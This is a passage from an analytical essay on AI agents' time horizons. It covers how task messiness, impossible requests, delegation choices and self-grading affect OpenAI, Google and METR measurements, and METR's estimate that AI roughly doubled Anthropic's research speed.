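Impossible requests reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, so that its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If 10% of the requests it receives are impossible, it needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the time-horizon formula, it reaches that rate on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon halves. To reach 50% overall, it needs to succeed at 56% of the others, which lowers its 50% horizon by only a fifth, to 96 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon on the full set of requests.

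A constant share of impossible requests would not slow the growth of either horizon, but a rising share would slow the growth of the 80% horizon more. If the share rose from 5% to 12% while the agent's ability stayed the same, its 80% horizon would fall by almost half. The share could rise if researchers wrote requests less carefully as agents got better, or started giving them problems that might have no solution.

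Errors in the estimated human times can also make the 80% horizon look too short. If OpenAI's classifier places some ten-minute jobs among the two-hour tasks and some ten-hour jobs among the short ones, success will differ less between the groups than it should. The line will then be too flat and reach 80% only at very short tasks.

Which horizon matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, she saves an average of about 73 minutes per task (0.46 × 180 − 10), even though the agent fails more often than not. But even an 80% success rate would be far too low for a change to a live payment system.

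Staff at OpenAI seem to find agents useful at these success rates. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred having the newest internal model over having help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The survey measured preference, not productivity, but it is a reason to doubt that agents with a 16-minute horizon help only with 16-minute jobs.

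### Company hours and METR hours

An hour of work at OpenAI may not be equivalent to an hour in METR's suite, because METR mostly times outsiders, while a company may be estimating how long its own staff would take. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, its time horizons need to be converted before they can be compared with METR's. The table applies METR's range to Naam's figures.

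| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in company time | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| The same tasks in outsiders' time | 1.3 to 4.8 hours | 45 minutes to 2.7 hours |
| Benchmark-based estimate | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
| Remaining gap | 2 to 7 times | 2 to 8 times |

The conversion removes most of the gap, but not all of it. Naam makes a similar point with a smaller correction. He accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, but notes that the gaps are more than tenfold.

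The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate is for a 50% success rate, it is 14 to 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours from the rough calculation. A difference in how long insiders and outsiders take could account for nearly all of this gap.

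But it isn't clear whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a related study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, estimated how long each request would take "an experienced human", which could mean someone who knows the code or a skilled newcomer. If it means a newcomer, OpenAI's hours are already close to METR's and need no conversion. METR's range is also rough. OpenAI could settle much of this by timing both employees and outside contractors on a sample of the tasks.

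A constant difference in units would leave the doubling time unchanged, so it cannot explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly.

### What researchers choose to delegate

People tend to give agents the tasks they expect them to complete. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks that would each take two to four hours, and they delegate 60 to agents, which complete 46% of them. If agents could complete only 10% of the other 40, their success rate on all 100 would be about 32%. The tasks that people keep probably include much of the messiest work. In its September data, OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of agents' output, and it says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

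Cheap agents can instead lower the success rate, because people can run many at once and use some to try ideas that will probably fail. Those failures would not be evidence that agents had become worse at anything. According to the Russian report, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

Changes in which tasks researchers assign to agents are a bigger problem for the trend. Infobae and EconoTimes both report OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise since March. One such change appears in the September data, where agents' work on monitoring and technical help increased notably between January and August. These two kinds of work have the highest success rates in the November figures.

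A shift like this can raise the average success rate even if agents don't improve. Suppose they succeed at 75% of monitoring and technical questions and 30% of everything else. If the easier work grows from 10% to 40% of their tasks, overall success rises from 34.5% to 48%. That 13.5-point increase is more than half of the 23-point rise OpenAI found on tasks of two to four hours. The actual effect on tasks of that length may be much smaller, since many technical questions probably take less than two hours.

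Researchers also give agents harder work as the models improve, which makes progress look slower than it is. OpenAI says its staff are delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Johnston and colleagues found a similar change among individual Codex users outside the company. The share who submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

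Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this change. If researchers only moved from three-hour to six-hour tasks, the success rate within each group would be unaffected. But grouping by length doesn't correct for messiness. A three-hour task might have been to write a script from exact instructions in March, and to find out why an experiment gave strange results in October. Agents could then have improved on both kinds of task by more than the published rates suggest.

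These biases work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. OpenAI could remove part of the uncertainty by calculating October's average with March's mix of work. Better still, it could save a sample of March requests, with the files and tools available at the time, and run each new model on them. That would turn part of the company's records into a benchmark of real, fairly messy work.

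### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI chose the tasks, built the classifier and published the results. It had a reason to want favorable results, because it had set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and used its measurements to declare the goal met. However, it also drew attention to a 25% success rate on inference code, which a company that wanted only to impress would be unlikely to do. Both posts also call for rules requiring AI companies to report such figures publicly.

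The classifier's mistakes may matter more than deliberate flattery. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. Suppose the classifier passes 10% of the tasks that agents failed and rejects 5% of those they completed. The true success rates for tasks of four to eight hours would then be about 3.5% and 29%, rather than the published 13% and 35%. Agents would be less capable than the published figures suggest but would have improved faster. But if newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, the classifier would pass more failed work in October, and the improvement would look larger than it was.

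The same concern applies to Google's data, which offer less detail to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research process from end to end. That fits Naam's short horizon for Google, but the report and the chart both come from Google.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, the company has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's figures. METR, an outside group, had deep access to Anthropic, including some of its records, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to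 research probably caused most of the acceleration.

This does not contradict Naam's short horizons, because agents can speed up research by doing many small tasks while people handle the rest. It gives no success rates by task length, and the published version leaves out some of the findings behind METR's conclusions. To measure how often the classifier is wrong, outside graders with similar access to OpenAI could judge a random sample of its tasks by hand, including those with uncertain outcomes.

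## Will messiness matter more as tasks get longer?

Many forecasts depend on when AI will be able to carry out projects that take people months, which are much longer than almost all the tasks that researchers have tested. If longer projects are also messier, a time horizon measured on clean tasks will overstate agents' abilities by a growing factor. The argument has three steps:

1. Projects that last months usually involve other people, shifting goals and slow feedback.
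2. Agents do worse under these conditions than on clean tasks of the same length.
3. Agents' horizon on real projects therefore falls further behind their horizon on clean tasks as both get longer.

METR's estimates support the first step. A good research paper, which can easily take months, would score 9 to 15 for messiness, while METR's own tasks average 3.2. In METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa adds that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. The evidence for the second step comes from METR's regression and the experiments with missing details, deadlines and unreliable tools, nearly all of which used much shorter tasks. The third step also depends on the assumptions that messiness keeps rising with task length and that each extra factor keeps hurting performance by about as much.

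### How quickly the gap could grow

METR's data give a rough size for both effects. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6, and each messiness factor lowers them by about 0.33 (the odds fall to 0.72 of their previous value). Together:

log-odds of success = 0.6 × log₂(h / t) − 0.33 × (m − 3)

Here h is an agent's 50% horizon on tasks with a messiness score of 3, t is the time a task takes a human, and m is the task's messiness score. Suppose an ordinary one-hour job scores 3, and the score rises by one each time the length doubles. A 500-hour project would then score 12, the middle of METR's range for a research paper. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the agent's 50% horizon on jobs that follow this pattern.

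| Horizon on tasks that score 3 | Horizon on jobs that get messier with length | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| 16 hours | 6 hours | 2.7 times |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 27 hours | 6 times |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 136 hours | 15 times |

Each doubling of the second horizon takes about 1.55 doublings of the first, so if the first doubled every 3.6 months, the second would double every 5.6 months. Yet in this example the agent's log-odds of success rise equally fast on every task, regardless of messiness. The horizon on real work could therefore be growing more slowly even though Kwa and colleagues found similar trends in the cleaner and messier halves of METR's suite.

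The gap would eventually stop growing, because most office work can score at most 14 for messiness, and jobs in the example reach that score at about 2,000 hours, or one working year. By the time agents could do half of all year-long jobs, the gap would have levelled off at about 65 times, a delay of about 22 months.

The gap may grow less than in the example, because the 0.6 figure already includes some of the effect of messiness, or it may grow more if each additional factor does more harm than the last.

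### Are longer tasks really messier?

METR's suite appears to be the only dataset with published evidence that messiness rises with task length. METR built most of those tasks itself, so the link may reflect how people design benchmarks more than what ordinary jobs are like. OpenAI could test the link on real work by having its classifier rate the messiness of researchers' requests as well as their length.

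Agents did about as well on the Remote Labor Index's longer freelance projects as on its shorter ones, which is indirect evidence against a strong link. But the index excludes projects that require conversations with the client, and these probably include many of the messiest long projects.

Some very long tasks are clean. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, cites agents writing a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions), which would take people weeks or months. She thinks that in early 2026 agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on such extremely well-specified tasks, while METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own task suite. The agents' results were imperfect, and a few showcase projects can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that a very precise specification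 can lengthen the horizon about eightfold.

It is also unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the agent and a person exchange several messages. The difference matters a lot, because a manager who corrects the agent's course every week turns a year-long project into about 50 week-long ones.

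### Slow feedback and training

The main reason to expect a lasting gap is that developers have little to train agents on for messy work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change in training raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, a developer needs about 390 attempts by both the old and new versions of the agent. For software repairs, a program can grade all 780 attempts cheaply. If an expert needs half a day to judge each attempt at a research project, grading them takes 390 working days.

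Developers could instead reward the steps along the way, which are easier to judge. But a literature review or a first experiment can look good and still lead to no useful result, and the developer may not find out until the project is over.

Kwa argues that a benchmark with automatic scoring would overestimate performance on real work unless it were more realistic than AI companies' own training tasks, and he thinks that would be hard to achieve.

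Longer horizons may also save people less work than they seem to. According to Kwa, an agent whose horizon doubles might need only half as many human interventions, but it would probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take longer. If each one took twice as long, the person would save no time. This could happen in a months-long project when an early mistake affects everything built on it.

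In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published by Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argues that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others. He compares this to Wright's law, which says that manufactured goods get cheaper at a predictable rate as total production grows. That rate differs between products. Wind turbines, for example, have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels. The analogy makes different rates of AI progress plausible but doesn't show which kinds of work will see slow progress. Self-driving is stronger evidence, because METR measured its slower progress directly.

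A company that automated AI research might speed up progress on everything, including messy work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common inference that AI would surpass people in all fields shortly after that. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and automated researchers would face a version of this problem. They could quickly raise any score that a program computes, but they would need a good way to measure a model's judgment before they could improve it.

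### Splitting and tidying long projects

The argument that the gap will shrink starts from the fact that people rarely do long projects in one piece. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on the ones before it. A simple browser game, which takes about eight hours, is somewhat easier to divide, although its parts keep affecting one another. People can usually break a month-long software project into separate pieces, and should nearly always do so for projects that take several years of work.

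If all long projects were collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign tasks, while others did the tasks and kept records. Because agents are cheap and patient, they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team would tolerate. The collaboration that Kwa mentions may then be less of an obstacle than it seems, because much of it exists to divide up work that one person could not finish in time.

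Cotra expects dividing the work into smaller tasks to succeed surprisingly well for many software projects, but probably not completely. People on a team benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole project that task lists don't fully capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this sense could itself take two months.

If people did those two months of planning and agents did everything else, the project would take a third as much human labour, but agents still couldn't do it alone. Whether they could ever do the whole project would depend on how quickly they improved at the planning, which is probably the messiest part of the work.

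Managers can also tidy a task before they delegate it. The manager with the slow checkout page could set a target of half a second, say that the fraud check must stay, and provide a copy of the page for testing. The job would then have clear scoring, a way to check the result, and an environment that is easy to reset. This takes the manager's time, so it makes most sense when the same kind of job comes up often. It works badly for research in which a large part of the job is finding out what would count as a good answer.

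Developers can also train agents directly on some kinds of mess, as Trinh and colleagues did with missing details. Missing details and outdated files are fairly easy to simulate, but it would be much harder to simulate a client whose priorities change in the third month of a project because of findings from the second.

Even if none of this narrowed the gap, a constant gap would only delay each milestone by a fixed time. The case for long-lasting limits on AI therefore depends on messiness increasing with task length, as in the table above, or on agents improving more slowly on messy work. Cotra's argument counts mainly against messiness increasing with length, and it is stronger for software than for work whose parts are hard to specify in advance. It does little to rule out slower improvement on messy work.

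### How forecasters allow for the gap

One method behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast treats the difference between benchmarks and real work as a series of gaps. It first estimates when AI will reach the top of METR's RE-Bench, then adds time for difficulties that RE-Bench mostly leaves out, including large codebases and work without ready-made feedback. This makes the allowance for messiness explicit, but the forecasters had to estimate most of the gaps by judgment.

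The AI Futures Project's later model depends heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If doublings get easier, growth speeds up. According to Kwa, changing this one setting can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that with his own settings and a steady exponential trend, the date would be 2035. He gave this figure little weight, partly because it also depends on how long a horizon such an AI would need, and people disagree a lot about that.

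Messiness could affect both the benchmark horizon an automated coder needs and the time each doubling takes. If real projects are ten times as hard to complete as their length suggests, the required horizon is ten times as long. If messiness also rises faster and faster with length, each doubling on real work will take longer than the last. Cotra's argument points the other way, because if long projects split easily into short ones, each doubling beyond some length requires little extra ability.

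In January 2026, Cotra's median estimate was that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. About a month later, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra raised her estimate to more than 100 hours but kept the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, partly because AI systems still seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity. She therefore allowed for a large gap between doing long software tasks and doing research, although she gave no separate number for it.

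Kwa and colleagues wrote in METR's 2025 paper that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work. Newman argues that many readers ignored this condition and took the statement as a forecast of AI that could replace most workers. He adds that METR's messiness score gives little weight to dealing with other people. He thinks the paper offers little evidence about when AI could do most jobs, except that it counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

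In the comments on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a forum copy of his article, Newman suggests substantially discounting METR's horizons because its maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. Applying the whole factor would reduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about 50 minutes to between 3 and 10 minutes of an experienced employee's time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this would delay every milestone by 8 to 15 months.

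Newman also noted that if experience saves proportionally more time on short tasks than on long ones, agents' time horizon, measured in experienced employees' time, has grown faster than METR's figures suggest. The discount would then shrink as tasks got longer. He was unsure how to handle this, and METR's sample of repairs is too small to settle the question.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. When they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their median answers rose, but only to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. They agreed that AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks would tell them little, since many already expected this by 2027. They evidently thought that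 success on long, open-ended projects would be better evidence about real research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, AI research at Anthropic had sped up considerably, even though the company's models could not yet do the most important parts alone. METR's staff spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

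METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores give a wide range of results.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
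| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Toby Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 times |

Ord, a philosopher, argues that part of the rise came from Claude Mythos, which had a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs tend to produce a one-time jump in ability. METR says the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

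METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours notes that the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

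Staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR rightly gave these answers very little weight. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them faster. Models in 2026 are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time the models save them.

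Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to Rodriguez, the removed evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously, so Ord's objection to the public scores doesn't address METR's whole case.

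METR's estimate has some independent support. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the estimate, but ended up convinced by it. Greenblatt, who according to Zvi had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The company might have been expected to exaggerate its progress before selling shares to the public. Some speed-up is therefore likely, and a factor of two is plausible but uncertain.

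### Does messy work hold research back?

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its result doesn't directly show whether models got better at messy work. The index may overstate overall progress because its tasks are easy to grade, but it may also understate it. Rodriguez reports METR's point that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A benchmark can miss large advances when models have already solved most of its questions.

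However, the work that produced those scores was real research, much of it messy. If AI made that research almost twice as fast, then the messy parts can't have held it back completely. A simple model shows how much they could have done so. Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If AI leaves a share u of the original working time unchanged and makes the rest s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

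S = 1 / (u + (1 − u) / s).

METR's estimates imply that AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast (80% of a doubling). Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the share it didn't speed up (u) could be at most 1/1.8, or 56%. With Ord's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, AI's contribution falls to about 1.32, and u could be as high as 76%. A large amount of messy work could therefore have gone no faster than before.

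Messy work could also become a bottleneck later. If u is 30%, AI needs to make the other work only 2.7 times as fast to produce the current speed-up. But research could not become more than 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3) unless AI sped up the messy work too.

The limit matters less if researchers can make up for scarce judgment by running more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". When trying ten ideas takes little effort, researchers need less skill at picking the best one beforehand.

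Kwa (2026) estimates the effect of faster coding on research at Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, he finds that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

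Under a standard economic formula, this could happen without any progress on the messy work. If research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2) while the other work stays the same. Another eightfold increase would double it again, so messy work slows the acceleration but never stops it.

Trying many ideas works best when a quick test shows which ones succeeded, as when researchers want to raise a benchmark score. It helps much less when an expert must study each result for days, or when an idea's flaw appears only months later. Anthropic could therefore keep speeding up progress on well-specified tasks while its models improve more slowly at judgment.

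People still do much of that judging. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting staff, although there are signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own. McCandlish understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. The speed-up is good evidence that people and agents together can do messy research faster, but weak evidence that agents could run a months-long project on their own.

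METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its understanding had changed several times as more data came in. Even a firm limit of 3.3x would be hard to notice at a company that had so far reached about 2x.
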